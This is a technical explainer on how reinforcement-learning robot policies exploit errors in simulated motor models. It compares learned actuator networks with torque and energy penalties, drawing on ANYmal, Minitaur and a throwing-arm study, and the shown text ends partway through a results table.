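# Learned actuator models and torque or energy penalties: two ways to stop robot policies exploiting simulated motors

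## What is the actuator gap, and how does a policy exploit it?

Most robots that have learned to walk, run or throw learned in a physics simulator. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely. This controller, called the policy, is usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to motor commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. That would mean months of continuous operation and many falls on a real robot, but it takes hours in a simulator.

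Engineers then copy the policy onto the real robot, where it often performs worse or falls over. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and the real machine the reality gap, and they often name the motors as a cause. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) names inaccurate actuator models and missing delays as two major causes. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) calls actuator dynamics "a dominant source of modeling errors", and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) attributes transfer failures mainly to actuator dynamics and communication delays. These are the judgements of people who build robots. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and the main alternative explanation is contact with the ground.

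An actuator is a joint's motor together with its gearbox, electronics and low-level software. The actuator gap is the difference between the torque or motion a simulated actuator produces for a command and what the real one produces for the same command.

### From command to torque

Take one joint in a robot's leg. Perhaps fifty times a second, the policy outputs a target angle for it. A simple control law turns the angle into a torque:

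torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × joint speed

This is PD (proportional-derivative) control. The P term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the D term resists motion like a damper. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) uses P = 85 Nm/rad and D = 0.6 Nm·s/rad on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, so the P term commands 8.5 Nm when the target is 0.1 rad (about six degrees) away. The simulated motor can already outperform the real one at this step. The position control built into the physics engine Bullet solves for a motor angle and speed that satisfy the PD law at the *end* of each time step, whereas a real servo can use only its current readings. Tan and colleagues point out that, with large gains, the simulated motor can stay steady while the real one oscillates.

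The target also has to travel from the computer running the policy to the electronics at the joint, and the sensor readings have to travel back. Every layer of software and hardware on the way adds some delay. In Bullet, commands take effect and readings return immediately.

The joint's electronics convert the wanted torque into a wanted current, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and then adjust the voltage until that current flows. A spinning motor, however, generates a voltage of its own that opposes the supply, known as back-EMF. In the model of Tan and colleagues:

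current = (supplied voltage − K × motor speed) / resistance

Here K is a constant of the motor. The faster the motor spins, the less voltage remains to drive current, and the less torque it can produce. At high currents, torque also levels off instead of rising in proportion to current. A simulator that omits these effects has what *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) describes as perfect torque tracking, while tracking on the real robot is degraded.

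The current also needs time to build up in the coils. Bao and colleagues emphasize this delay. They treat the motor as a low-pass filter on torque commands, and say that leaving the filter out encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. How much the delay matters depends on the drive. Bjelonic and colleagues found that the current loop in a drive they built could follow commands up to about 346 Hz, while a policy that updates 50 times a second can't command anything faster than 25 Hz. On hardware like that, the shortage of voltage at high speed is a bigger problem than the delay.

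The motor drives the joint through a gearbox, which multiplies the motor's torque, divides its speed, and makes the rotor much harder to accelerate from the joint's side. Friction in the gearbox reduces the torque, partly by a constant amount and partly by an amount that grows with speed. ANYmal's series elastic actuators also have a spring between the gearbox and the joint, so torque reaches the joint only as the spring winds up. Fey, Margolis and colleagues note in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* that harmonic drives, which are compact gears with a high ratio, introduce nonlinear friction, lag and hysteresis (the torque depends on which way the joint has just been moving).

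In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) define the ideal actuator model as having no communication delay and generating any commanded torque instantly. They explain that real actuators are hard to model with equations because they have nested feedback loops, internal states that no sensor measures, and friction that changes abruptly. An earlier hand-built model of ANYmal's actuator had nearly a hundred parameters.

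### Two errors in numbers

Bjelonic and colleagues put ANYmal's combined delay from all sources at 7.5 ms. If a joint follows a target moving at 8 rad/s, just under the joint's top speed of 8.5 rad/s, the target moves 0.06 rad in that time. The position error in the control law is therefore out of date by that amount, and with a gain of 85 Nm/rad, the torque is wrong by about 5 Nm.

That is only about 6% of the joint's 89 Nm maximum, but it comes as the leg reverses direction. The motor keeps pushing the old way for another 7.5 ms, and a late correction can amplify the wobble it should have stopped. If the same delay affected the measured angle instead of the target, the effect would be worse. To a first approximation, it would subtract P × delay, or 0.64 Nm·s/rad, from the damping term, which is more than the 0.6 that the control law provides. Friction in a real gearbox adds some damping,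 so the joint might still be stable. But this effect is why Tan and colleagues say that instant feedback gives a simulated controller a much larger region of stability than the same controller has on hardware.

The second example concerns strength. The hip of Tytan, another ETH Zurich quadruped, has a maximum torque of 140 Nm and a maximum speed of 16.8 rad/s. It can't reach both at once. Fey and colleagues use a straight-line torque-speed limit in their simulator:

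available torque = maximum torque × (1 − speed / maximum speed)

At 8.4 rad/s, half the maximum speed, the straight-line rule leaves 70 Nm. That gives 588 watts of mechanical power, the most this hip could deliver at any speed under the rule. A simulated motor with only the torque cap would still give 140 Nm there, or 1,176 watts, and at top speed it would produce four times the hip's 588-watt maximum. The straight line is a simplification, since the limit that Bjelonic and colleagues draw for this hip is flat at low speed and slopes down only where back-EMF starts to limit torque. A policy that jumps or throws with the simulated motor may be relying on power that the real motor can't deliver.

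### Why training finds the errors

Training selects for movements that earn high reward in simulation, so it favors those that benefit from errors in the simulated motors. If a policy ran into these errors only by chance, the actuator gap would just be a nuisance, making some movements a little worse on the robot and others a little better.

Imagine ten gaits, each truly worth 10 points, and a simulator that scores each one either 9 or 11 on the toss of a coin. On average the simulator is right about every gait. But training keeps the gait with the highest score, and the chance that at least one of the ten got an 11 is 99.9%. So the winner almost always looks a point better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. For simulators with parameters drawn at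 random, they define it as

E[ max over policies of simulated return ] − max over policies of E[ return ] ≥ 0

where E is the average over draws and the return is the total reward a policy collects. The first term picks the best policy separately for each draw and then averages, so it can take advantage of the luck in each draw. The second has to pick one policy for all of them. The difference is never negative, and it appears even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased. A neural network can express far more than ten gaits, which gives the selection far more errors to choose from.

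An ideal actuator model makes simulated movements look mostly better than they are, because it leaves out delay, friction, falling torque and heat, which mostly make a robot's job harder. Several of these errors also grow with speed or torque, so the most violent movements benefit most. During training, a random twitch that uses torque a real motor couldn't deliver scores slightly higher, the next update makes it more common, and the process repeats over millions of steps. The choice of reward matters too. Fey and colleagues argue that a reward for following a reference motion keeps the policy close to sensible movement, while a reward for throwing a ball as far as possible lets it find whatever movements the simulator scores too highly. They call the outcome reward hacking.

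Exploitation means gaining simulated reward from behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. The word implies no intent, and not every simulator error leads to exploitation. Suppose a robot walks at 0.9 m/s where the simulator predicted 1.0. If the same gait would still have earned the most reward in a corrected simulator, the policy has lost some performance but exploited nothing. If the gait earned the most reward because its kicks used 140 Nm at a speed where the real motor can deliver only 70 Nm, the policy has exploited the error, and a different gait would have come first in a corrected simulator.

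Some failures are hard to classify as either exploitation or bad luck. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) notes that simulators often underestimate friction, and that the resulting commands can be too weak to move a real robot. This is bad luck if stronger commands would have scored just as well in simulation. But if the reward penalized effort, the weak commands scored higher because the simulated friction was too low, so the policy exploited the error. The robot stands still in both cases, so a failure on hardware doesn't by itself show exploitation.

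### Five kinds of error

It helps to sort the omissions by what kind of mistake they are, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Kind of error | What the ideal model leaves out | What a policy can come to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delay in commands and readings, slow build-up of current | Corrections quicker than the hardware can make |
| Strength | The fall in torque with speed, levelling-off at high current | Full torque during fast movements |
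| Friction and compliance | Gear losses, hysteresis, springs and flexing parts | Limbs that swing freely, tiny movements that real friction would swallow |
| Sensor or joint offset | A joint whose measured zero angle is slightly off | Exact postures, for instance close to a joint's end stop |
| Missing physical limits | Heat, battery current, protective shutdowns, breakage | Long or violent effort at no cost |

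Errors in timing, strength and friction vary with what the joint is doing at each moment. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) makes the same point about unmodelled friction, torque limits and latency, and distinguishes them from static parameters that have the wrong value.

With a gain of 85 Nm/rad, an offset of 0.02 rad in a joint's zero position adds a steady 1.7 Nm of torque. An offset is probably the hardest of the five to exploit because it can go either way and differs from joint to joint, so it mostly just reduces accuracy.

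The missing limits are a separate problem, because even a perfect prediction of torque would not supply them. ANYmal's battery limits the whole robot to 32 A, regardless of how much current each motor could draw alone. Fey and colleagues use a robot arm that can enter a protective state, set by its manufacturer, when it draws too much power. During development, they also had to reinforce the arm after two of its links failed structurally, which cannot happen in simulation unless someone programs it.

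### The remedies

One remedy is to make the simulated motor behave more like the real one. Engineers record how the hardware responds to commands, then either train a neural network on the recordings to predict a joint's torque (an actuator network) or adjust a few physical quantities, such as friction, inertia and delay, until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion (parameter identification). The reward can stay the same. If a movement earned extra reward only because the old motor model was wrong, an accurate model removes that extra reward, so training no longer favors the movement. This depends on the model being accurate in the states the policy reaches, including those missing from the recordings.

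The other remedy leaves the simulated motor alone and changes the reward. The designer subtracts penalties for torque, power, joint speed or closeness to a joint's limits, each multiplied by a weight. Tan and colleagues, for example, reward distance covered and subtract a penalty for energy use. A fast, forceful kick may still get more out of the simulated motor than the real one can give, but it now incurs a penalty, and with a large enough weight a gentler movement earns a higher total reward. This method needs no hardware data, but it does need the simulator's errors to occur mainly in the regimes that the penalties discourage, and weights that discourage those regimes without discouraging the task.

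A third technique, domain randomization, accompanies both so often that it is hard to discuss either without it. The simulator's parameters vary during training, usually with a fresh draw at the start of each attempt, and the policy has to do well on average over all the draws:

J(policy) = E over parameters ξ of [ return of the policy in a simulator with parameters ξ ]

For actuators, ξ typically includes delay, motor efficiency, friction and the gains of the PD law. Because these vary during training, a trick that works at only one value of the delay no longer earns a high reward. The idea predates deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to 1995 work by Jakobi and others, who added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and achieved arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot.

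Randomization reduces the selection problem without removing it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters prove that the winning policy's expected score, which is inflated by luck, falls or stays level as the number of sampled simulators grows. But the proof applies only to the distribution of simulators the designer chose, which may not include the real motor. If every sampled simulator has simple friction and none has the hysteresis of a harmonic drive, more samples won't teach the policy to handle hysteresis. Widening the ranges may also reduce performance on the real motor, because the policy must tolerate every motor in them. Hwangbo and colleagues say that people usually combine randomization with a better simulator, because improving the simulator is cumbersome and often impossible to complete, while robustness can compromise performance.

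## How does an actuator network work, and what did it achieve on ANYmal?

Hwangbo and colleagues trained the first actuator network in 2019, for ANYmal. Their robot was an earlier, lighter ANYmal than the one whose gains and limits appear above. It weighed about 32 kg and had twelve identical series elastic actuators, three in each leg. Its joints could deliver at most 40 Nm and turn at up to 12 rad/s.

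Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the part of ANYmal that is difficult to model, which is the chain of electronics, gearbox and spring between the policy's command and the torque at the joint, including its delays. They left the body and its contact with the ground to a conventional physics engine. ANYmal's links are rigid and turn on good ball bearings, so ordinary mechanics describes them well. The same network can be used for any task, since walking and getting up from a fall need different rewards but use the same motors.

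### Six numbers in, one torque out

For each joint, the network takes the position error (target angle minus actual angle) and the joint speed, each at the present moment, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago. It returns the torque at the joint:

torque(t) = f( error(t), error(t − 10 ms), error(t − 20 ms), speed(t), speed(t − 10 ms), speed(t − 20 ms) )

The older readings stand in for states that no sensor measures, such as the motor's own speed, because those states affected how the joint moved over the last few hundredths of a second.

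Suppose the position error has grown from 0.02 rad to 0.06 and then to 0.10 over the last 20 ms. The position gain on this robot was 50 Nm/rad, so an ideal motor would now produce 5 Nm, ignoring the small damping term. A motor that responds 10 ms late would produce only 3 Nm, because it is still acting on the error of 0.06. If the error had stayed at 0.10 throughout, the late motor would produce the full 5 Nm. A model needs the earlier readings as well as the current error to distinguish these cases. The real actuator's response time also depends on the size of the movement, which is one reason to use a neural network rather than a weighted average of past errors.

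Hwangbo and colleagues recommend a history comfortably longer than the communication delays and the mechanical response time combined. Closely spaced readings take longer to process and make the network more likely to overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of the recordings that won't recur. But readings 10 ms apart may miss what the actuator does above about 100 Hz. Even in this first demonstration of the method, they relied partly on a reward penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's output to compensate for that weakness.

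The function f is a small network with three hidden layers of 32 units. Each unit sums its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the result through the softsign function, x / (1 + |x|), which is smooth and stays between −1 and 1. The network has roughly 2,400 adjustable numbers, far more than the nearly one hundred parameters of the earlier hand-built model, but none of them has to be looked up in a data sheet. The better-known tanh function gave about the same accuracy, but evaluating the network for all twelve joints took 31.6 microseconds with tanh and 12.2 with softsign. That difference adds up over the hundreds of millions of simulated steps needed to train a policy.

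The network handles one joint at a time, which assumes that the actuators don't affect each other. This assumption is reasonable for separate electric motors, but Hwangbo and colleagues warn that it might fail for hydraulic actuators that share an accumulator, where one large network for all the joints might work better.

### Four minutes of data

Training the network requires the correct torque for every set of inputs. ANYmal can provide this because each joint has a spring, and encoders measure how far it deflects. The deflection gives the torque to a resolution of about 0.2 Nm. Many robots have no equivalent sensor, which has limited the use of the method in its original form.

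For the recordings, a simple controller moved the robot's feet along sine waves of 5 to 10 cm at frequencies from 1 to 25 Hz. The feet kept touching and leaving the ground, roughly as they would in walking, and the researchers disturbed the robot by hand to add variety. Less than four minutes of recording was enough. At 400 readings per second from each of twelve joints, four minutes gives about 1.15 million samples. The researchers trained the network on about 90% of the data and kept the rest for validation.

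When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the trained model produced unnatural oscillations in the simulator, before any policy had run on the robot.

The finished network fits into the training loop as follows:

1. The physics engine computes the robot's new position and velocity from the current joint torques.
2. The program adds each joint's speed and position error to a short history.
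3. The policy takes the robot's state and this history and outputs twelve target angles.
4. The actuator network turns the targets and the history into twelve torques for the physics engine, and the loop starts again.

With an ideal actuator model, step 4 would just be the PD formula. The network needs much more computation, and step 4 took up about half of the simulator's running time. The simulator still ran nearly 500,000 time steps per second, roughly a thousand times faster than real time. A walking policy took four hours to train on a desktop computer, and a policy for getting up after a fall took eleven.

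As further precautions alongside the network, Hwangbo and colleagues trained each policy on 30 versions of ANYmal, varying link masses by up to 15% and centres of mass and joint placements by up to 2 cm. They also added noise to the velocity readings and penalized torque, joint speed and sudden changes in torque, among other things, in the reward. The randomization they describe does not include the actuators, so the policy always trained with the same motor delay and strength.

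### How accurate were the torques?

They checked the network against measured torques twice, first on recordings they had held out from training, and then on data from the robot while trained policies controlled it.

| Average torque error | Actuator network | Ideal actuator model |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data (sine-wave foot motions) | 0.740 Nm | 3.55 Nm |
| Data from trained policies | 0.966 Nm | 5.74 Nm |

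On the validation data, the network's error is about a fifth of the ideal model's. This is the easier test, because the validation data comes from the same few minutes of sine-wave motion as the training data.

The data from trained policies matters more for exploitation because those policies had trained against the network. If they had settled in regions where the network was badly wrong, its average error should have risen sharply. It rose by about 30%, to a little over 2% of the joint's maximum torque, compared with about 14% for the ideal model on the same data.

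This is good evidence that the policies found no large, lasting errors in the network. But the average would barely change if the network made a brief mistake each time a foot landed, or a small error that always happened to help the policy. The increase from 0.740 to 0.966 Nm is also a first sign of distribution shift, in which a model loses accuracy on inputs unlike its training data.

### The policies that fell

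Hwangbo and colleagues then compared actuator models by testing the resulting policies on the robot. They used an identical procedure to train walking policies with two other actuator models: the ideal model and an analytical model, which is a set of equations written by hand. The analytical model ran the same controller code as the real drive, and its physical parameters came from experiments and design software. The researchers then spent more than a week adjusting its latency, damping and friction to bring its predictions closer to the recorded torques, "without much success".

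Neither policy could take a single step on the robot without falling, and in both cases the limbs shook violently. The policy trained with the actuator network walked throughout a five-minute test without a failure.

They say the explanation is probably delay. The ideal model has no delay. The analytical model had several sources of delay tuned to real data, but when a spring makes the response time depend on the size of the movement, one latency setting can't be right for both small corrections and large swings.

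All three policies in this experiment were trained with the same effort penalties, but two of them still fell. On this robot, penalties at those weights did not make up for a poor motor model, and a better model fixed the problem without any change to the reward.

A plausible reason the penalties didn't help is that they can only discourage behavior that occurs in the simulator. When the simulated motor responds instantly, a policy can make very quick corrections without causing oscillation, so a penalty on torque changes has little shaking to reduce. The shaking starts on the real robot, after training, because the corrections arrive late.

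With the ideal actuator model, heavier penalties on joint speed or on changes in torque might have produced a gentler policy that could cope with the real delays. Hwangbo and colleagues say that tuning the cost function for walking took about two days, and they don't report tuning it again for the other two actuator models. Heavier penalties might also have produced a robot that stood still, which the researchers say happens when penalties on torque and speed are high. They don't report training with the ideal model at a range of penalty weights and trying each policy on the robot, which would be needed to find out.

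The policies that failed had also trained without randomized motors. A year earlier, Tan and colleagues had transferred running gaits to a small quadruped called Minitaur, using an analytical motor model together with randomized dynamics. Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, with no gearbox or spring, so they are much easier to describe with equations. The failure on ANYmal is therefore evidence against one hand-tuned model of a difficult actuator, but only weak evidence against analytical models in general. Hwangbo and colleagues don't give a torque error for their analytical model, so it isn't clear how accurate it was. Their figures show only that an average error of about 1 Nm was good enough and one of nearly 6 Nm was not.

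The two policies that fell had probably exploited the simulator in the strict sense, because changing the actuator model led training to produce a different policy that worked. A direct check would be to run the policy trained with the ideal motor in the simulator that contains the actuator network. If it shook and fell there too, its high score must have depended on the ideal motor. This check needs no hardware, but the published results don't include it.

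The successful policies kept working on the same robot for more than three months without modification. In that time the robot became worn, gained about 2 kg of equipment, and received a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original, although the network had learned from the original springs. This suggests that the motor model doesn't have to be perfect, but the errors in the ideal model were evidently too large for the policies to tolerate.

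### Walking, running and getting up

On the robot, the policy trained with the network had an average forward speed within 2.2% of the command. The error in simulation was about half as large, so the two differed by around one percentage point at ordinary walking speeds, up to 1 m/s.

Hwangbo and colleagues also compared the learned controller with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed from simplified physical models of the robot. They gave both controllers the same random speed commands for 30 seconds.

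| | Policy trained with actuator network | Best existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in linear speed | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Average error in turning rate | 0.174 rad/s | 0.278 rad/s |
| Average torque | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |

The older controller's errors are about 60% larger on both measures. (The paper gives 95% for linear speed, which doesn't match the averages it reports.) These are impressive results for a policy that had never trained on hardware, but they compare two entire approaches to control. Part of the reduction in torque came from the learned gait's straighter knees, a posture in which the older controller would have fallen much more often. Only the comparison with the two policies that fell isolates the effect of the actuator model.

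The running experiment is more informative about motor limits. The researchers trained a separate policy for speed, then slowly raised the commanded speed to 1.6 m/s on the real robot. The policy reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on hardware, compared with ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s. During the run, the joints reached both their maximum torque of 40 Nm and their maximum speed of 12 rad/s, though Hwangbo and colleagues don't claim that any joint reached both at once.

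The policy used the motors' full range, and the gait still transferred to the real robot. The reward penalized torque and joint speed, but lightly enough that the policy could reach the motors' limits when speed required it. A designer relying on penalties alone would normally try to keep the policy well away from those limits, so a more accurate motor model can give access to performance that a cautious reward would prevent. Hwangbo and colleagues write that the policy can "exploit the full capacity of the hardware", which here means using capacity the real motors have.

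At high speed, the robot was 1.25% below the commanded 1.6 m/s in simulation and 6.25% below it on hardware. The gap between simulation and hardware had therefore grown from about one percentage point at walking speed to five. The model may lose accuracy toward the limits, although more slipping at the feet could have the same effect. The experiment also didn't include a high-speed policy trained with any other actuator model. Given the failures at walking speed, such a policy would almost certainly have fallen, but without that comparison the experiment can't show how much of the 1.5 m/s was due to the network.

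The running gait resembled a trot with unusually long phases in the air, of unequal length, a pattern not commonly seen in animals. An engineer who saw it only in simulation might well have suspected that the policy was exploiting a flaw in the physics. But the gait worked on the robot, so strange movement is evidently a poor test for exploitation.

The third task was getting up after a fall. The robot has to swing its legs and roll its body over, making contact with the ground in unpredictable places. The policy worked on the first attempt on hardware. The researchers then raised its success rate to 100% by relaxing the constraints on joint speed, and it righted the robot from all nine poses they tested, including one that was almost upside down. They don't report the earlier success rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. But the constraints had reduced performance somewhat, and the policy,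 trained with a good motor model, could work without such tight limits.

*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) reused the actuator model to train a controller with separate policies for rolling upright, standing up and walking, and a fourth network that chose between them. ANYmal recovered within five seconds in more than 97% of over 100 trials. This is stronger evidence than the original nine trials that policies trained with the actuator network transfer reliably, although the study included no comparison with another motor model.

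### Who uses actuator networks now?

By 2025 and 2026, the method had become a routine option for four-legged robots but was still fairly unusual for other robots. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Nvidia's widely used framework for training robots in simulation and lists neural networks among its standard actuator types. The framework supplies two examples, the 2019 design and a later one based on an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one time step to the next. Users often combine such networks with an explicit limit on the torque available at each motor speed.

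Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, followed the 2019 method on the Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped, using three layers of 64 units instead of 32. They report "significant challenges" transferring their policy before adding the network, and speeds of up to 2.0 m/s with it. This agrees with the ANYmal result but is only weak additional evidence, because they give no measurements of the earlier failures.

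Some groups choose a different motor model for each robot. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) uses an actuator network for the quadruped ANYmal-D and a conventional electric-motor model with fitted parameters for the two-legged TRON1. Hwangbo also co-authored *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses equations instead of a network to model the actuators of a hydraulic quadruped weighing over 300 kg. In that paper's comparison, the equations did better than neural networks when data was limited. The robot's hydraulic cylinders are interconnected, which the 2019 paper listed as a likely difficulty for networks that treat each joint separately.

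The need for torque sensors has probably slowed the spread of the method. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, write that its use beyond quadruped locomotion is "only slowly gaining traction". They list a few cases, including a hydraulic excavator, a tendon-driven finger, and the robot arm of Fey and colleagues. Their own network, for an arm with pneumatic muscles, learns from joint positions without torque measurements, but it took about 1.4 hours of recordings, compared with four minutes for ANYmal. *Contact-UAN* (2026) describes actuator networks for the Unitree G1 humanoid, with one network for each of five groups of joints, sorted by motor type.

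The original ANYmal network is now out of date. ANYbotics, which makes the robot, has a newer LSTM-based version trained on a larger dataset. Bjelonic and colleagues used it as the baseline in 2025 when they tested whether a few fitted motor parameters could do the same job.

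## Where can a learned actuator model still be wrong?

An actuator network is most reliable near the motions in its training recordings, but policy training can move the simulated robot away from them, because each update changes the joint speeds, position errors and torques it passes through. Where the recordings have no examples, the network still outputs a torque, with no sign that it is extrapolating. If that torque is higher than the real motor would produce, training favors motions that exploit the error, just as it does with an ideal motor model.

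Problems can begin early in training, when the policy's commands are almost random and the simulated robot keeps falling over. Lee and colleagues tried networks trained only on ordinary walking for their hydraulic quadruped. These networks often returned unreasonable torques when the robot was unstable, and training broke down. An error that raises the reward is harder to notice than a breakdown, because it looks like progress until someone runs the policy on the robot.

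### Has anyone caught a policy exploiting an actuator network?

According to *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), ANYmal's actuator network still allowed high torques at the motor's maximum velocity. A policy could exploit this error because a brushless DC motor can't deliver those torques. The fix was to cap the torque with a linear torque-speed limit.

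A learned actuator model may miss the limit on a motor's torque at high speed because of the recordings it was trained on. To learn the limit, the network needs examples in which a joint is already turning at full speed and the controller requests much more torque, but the motor delivers little. Ordinary foot motions rarely produce that combination, but training a policy for speed easily could.

The stated reason for the cap is the motor's physics, though, not a failed policy. No published experiment seems to show a policy gaining reward from an error in an actuator network and then failing on hardware because of it. The risk is inferred from how training works and from what has happened with a more ambitious type of learned model.

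*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a learned model of an entire robot, ANYmal D. The model predicts how the robot will move and whether the episode is about to end. The auditors rebuilt it from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, and their versions predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained in these learned simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine.

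The recordings contained no falls, so the models had no examples of one to learn from. In what the audit calls model exploitation, the failed policies also produced simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy.

An actuator network models only the motors. The physics engine still computes whether the robot falls, so the network can't remove falls from the simulation. But the audit is a reason not to rely on held-out recordings, the easier of the two tests that Hwangbo and colleagues ran on their network.

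### Small errors add up

A simulator feeds each prediction into the next, so an error that is tiny in one step can become large over many. For a single joint, the relation that Schneider and colleagues derive comes down to

position error after one step = (time step)² × torque error / inertia

In a simulation with a 2 ms time step, a torque error of 0.1 Nm on a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² puts the joint angle off by four millionths of a radian after one step. If the same error persists for a second (500 steps) and nothing corrects it, the angle is off by 0.5 rad, or 29 degrees. If the error has the same size but a random sign at each step, the typical drift after a second is only about 0.026 rad.

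A small error that is always in the same direction is much worse than one that averages out. Training makes this more of a concern because it favors policies that exploit errors that consistently increase reward.

In normal use, feedback limits the effect of torque errors because the control law pulls the joint back toward its target. With the 2019 ANYmal's gain of 50 Nm/rad, a steady error of 0.1 Nm would shift the joint by only 0.002 rad. This is probably partly why Hwangbo and colleagues could tolerate an average torque error of about 1 Nm. But in a simulator with an actuator network, the network also produces the correcting torque, so if drift carries the joint outside the range of the recordings, the correction may be wrong too.

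The usual way to train such a network doesn't prepare it for this, because the network predicts each torque from a real history and its own errors never affect its later inputs. Jeremy Dao and Alan Fern ran into the problem in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*. They fitted small correction networks to make one simulated quadruped behave like another with different joint friction and inertia. When they scored the networks one step at a time and reset the simulator after each step, the corrected simulator was further from its target than the uncorrected one. Policies fine-tuned in the corrected simulator did worse than the starting policy.

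Training over longer stretches to keep errors from growing isn't always worthwhile. When Schneider and colleagues scored their network over up to 30 steps, predictions over a full second improved slightly, but single-step predictions got worse and training took 12 hours instead of 25 minutes. They went back to single steps. Their recordings covered the robot's range of motion well, which may have left fewer gaps where errors could grow.

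### When the labels are wrong

More data can't fix a network trained on inaccurate torques. ANYmal's springs measure torque on the output side of the gearbox, after friction losses. Without such a sensor, engineers can estimate torque from the motor current, but this gives the torque on the input side, before those losses.

Suppose the training label is 20 Nm of joint torque, calculated from the motor current, and the gearbox loses 3 Nm to friction. When the motor speeds up the arm, the arm receives only 17 Nm. When a load pushes the joint backward against the motor, friction acts the other way, and the joint resists with 23 Nm. A network that reproduces the labels perfectly is wrong by 3 Nm in both cases, but its validation error is zero because the validation labels have the same error.

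If the simulator doesn't add the friction back separately, then whenever the policy accelerates the arm, it gets 3 Nm of torque that the real arm would lose to friction. Fey and colleagues say that current gives accurate torque estimates only in actuators with low gear ratios, which a load can easily turn backward. The harmonic drives in their robot's arm have high gear ratios and are hard to turn backward.

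### Learning corrections from joint angles

Their alternative is the Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN), which needs no torque measurements. It keeps the simulator's ordinary motor model and adds a corrective torque at each joint. The correction is good if the simulated joint then moves as the real one did:

minimize ‖ real next state − simulated next state with torque (τ + correction) ‖

Here τ is the commanded torque. The only measurements this requires are joint angles and speeds, which almost every robot has from its encoders.

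The robot was a Unitree B2, a 60 kg quadruped, with a 6.8 kg Unitree Z1 Pro arm on its back. Fey and colleagues used UAN only for the arm. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and runs every 5 ms. It takes the last 20 position errors and speed errors from one joint at a time. These cover 100 ms, five times the span of the 2019 network's history. Joints near the base carry more load than those near the gripper, so sharing one network across all the arm's joints gives it data from a range of loads. Using only one joint's errors as input also makes the network less able to memorize how the arm's links push on one another.

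The recordings came from three types of signal:

- Square waves of torque, sent to one joint while the others held still.
- Sine waves, sent in the same way. For each type of wave, the researchers swept 12 combinations of amplitude and frequency, and each joint gave about 50 seconds of data.
- Random torques to all joints at once for about five minutes, with a new value every 5 to 400 ms.

The recordings total around ten minutes. Fey and colleagues left out recordings of a trained policy because they wanted to cover as many states as possible and avoid overfitting to one style of movement.

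Nobody knows the correct value of the corrective torque, so there are no labels to fit. The researchers instead trained UAN by reinforcement learning, the same method that trains the policy:

1. Pick a random moment in the recordings and set the simulated arm to the position and speed that the real arm had then.
2. Replay the recorded torques for 20 seconds, which is 4,000 steps, while the network adds its corrections.
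3. At every step, reward the network for keeping the simulated joint close to the recorded one, with a small bonus for smooth corrections.

The reward for closeness combines a penalty proportional to the error with three bonuses of increasing strictness. For a single joint with an error of e radians, it is

−1.5 |e| + 4 exp(−100 e²) + 4 exp(−300 e²) + 5 exp(−1000 e²)

A perfect match scores 13 points, an error of 0.03 rad scores about 8.7, and an error of 0.1 rad scores about 1.5. The lenient terms guide the network when the simulated arm is far off, and the strict terms reward further improvement once the arm is close.

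The 20-second rollouts are meant to address compounding error. A correction that looks good for one step but makes the arm drift away loses reward over later steps, so the network learns to remain stable on inputs that its own earlier corrections produced.

UAN corrects any mismatch between simulated and real joint motion, whatever the cause. Fey and colleagues took the arm's masses and inertias from the manufacturer's file. If one of those figures is wrong, the network may learn a torque that compensates for the error in the recorded movements but not when the arm holds a weight. They don't report testing this.

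### Six ways to simulate a throwing arm

Fey and colleagues tested whether the better model led to better policies by training throwing policies in six versions of the simulator and running them on the real arm. They mounted the arm on a fixed base so that a falling quadruped couldn't affect the comparison. "Armature" in the table is the rotor's inertia as it appears at the joint.

| Version of the simulator | What is different about it | Result on the real arm |
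|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | Strayed widely and never threw the ball |
| Domain randomization | Control gains, friction and armature vary | Unstable |
| Online adaptation | Randomization, plus a module that estimates the dynamics while the robot runs | Unstable |
| Fitted parameters | Friction, damping and armature fitted to the recordings | Promising in simulation, transferred less well |
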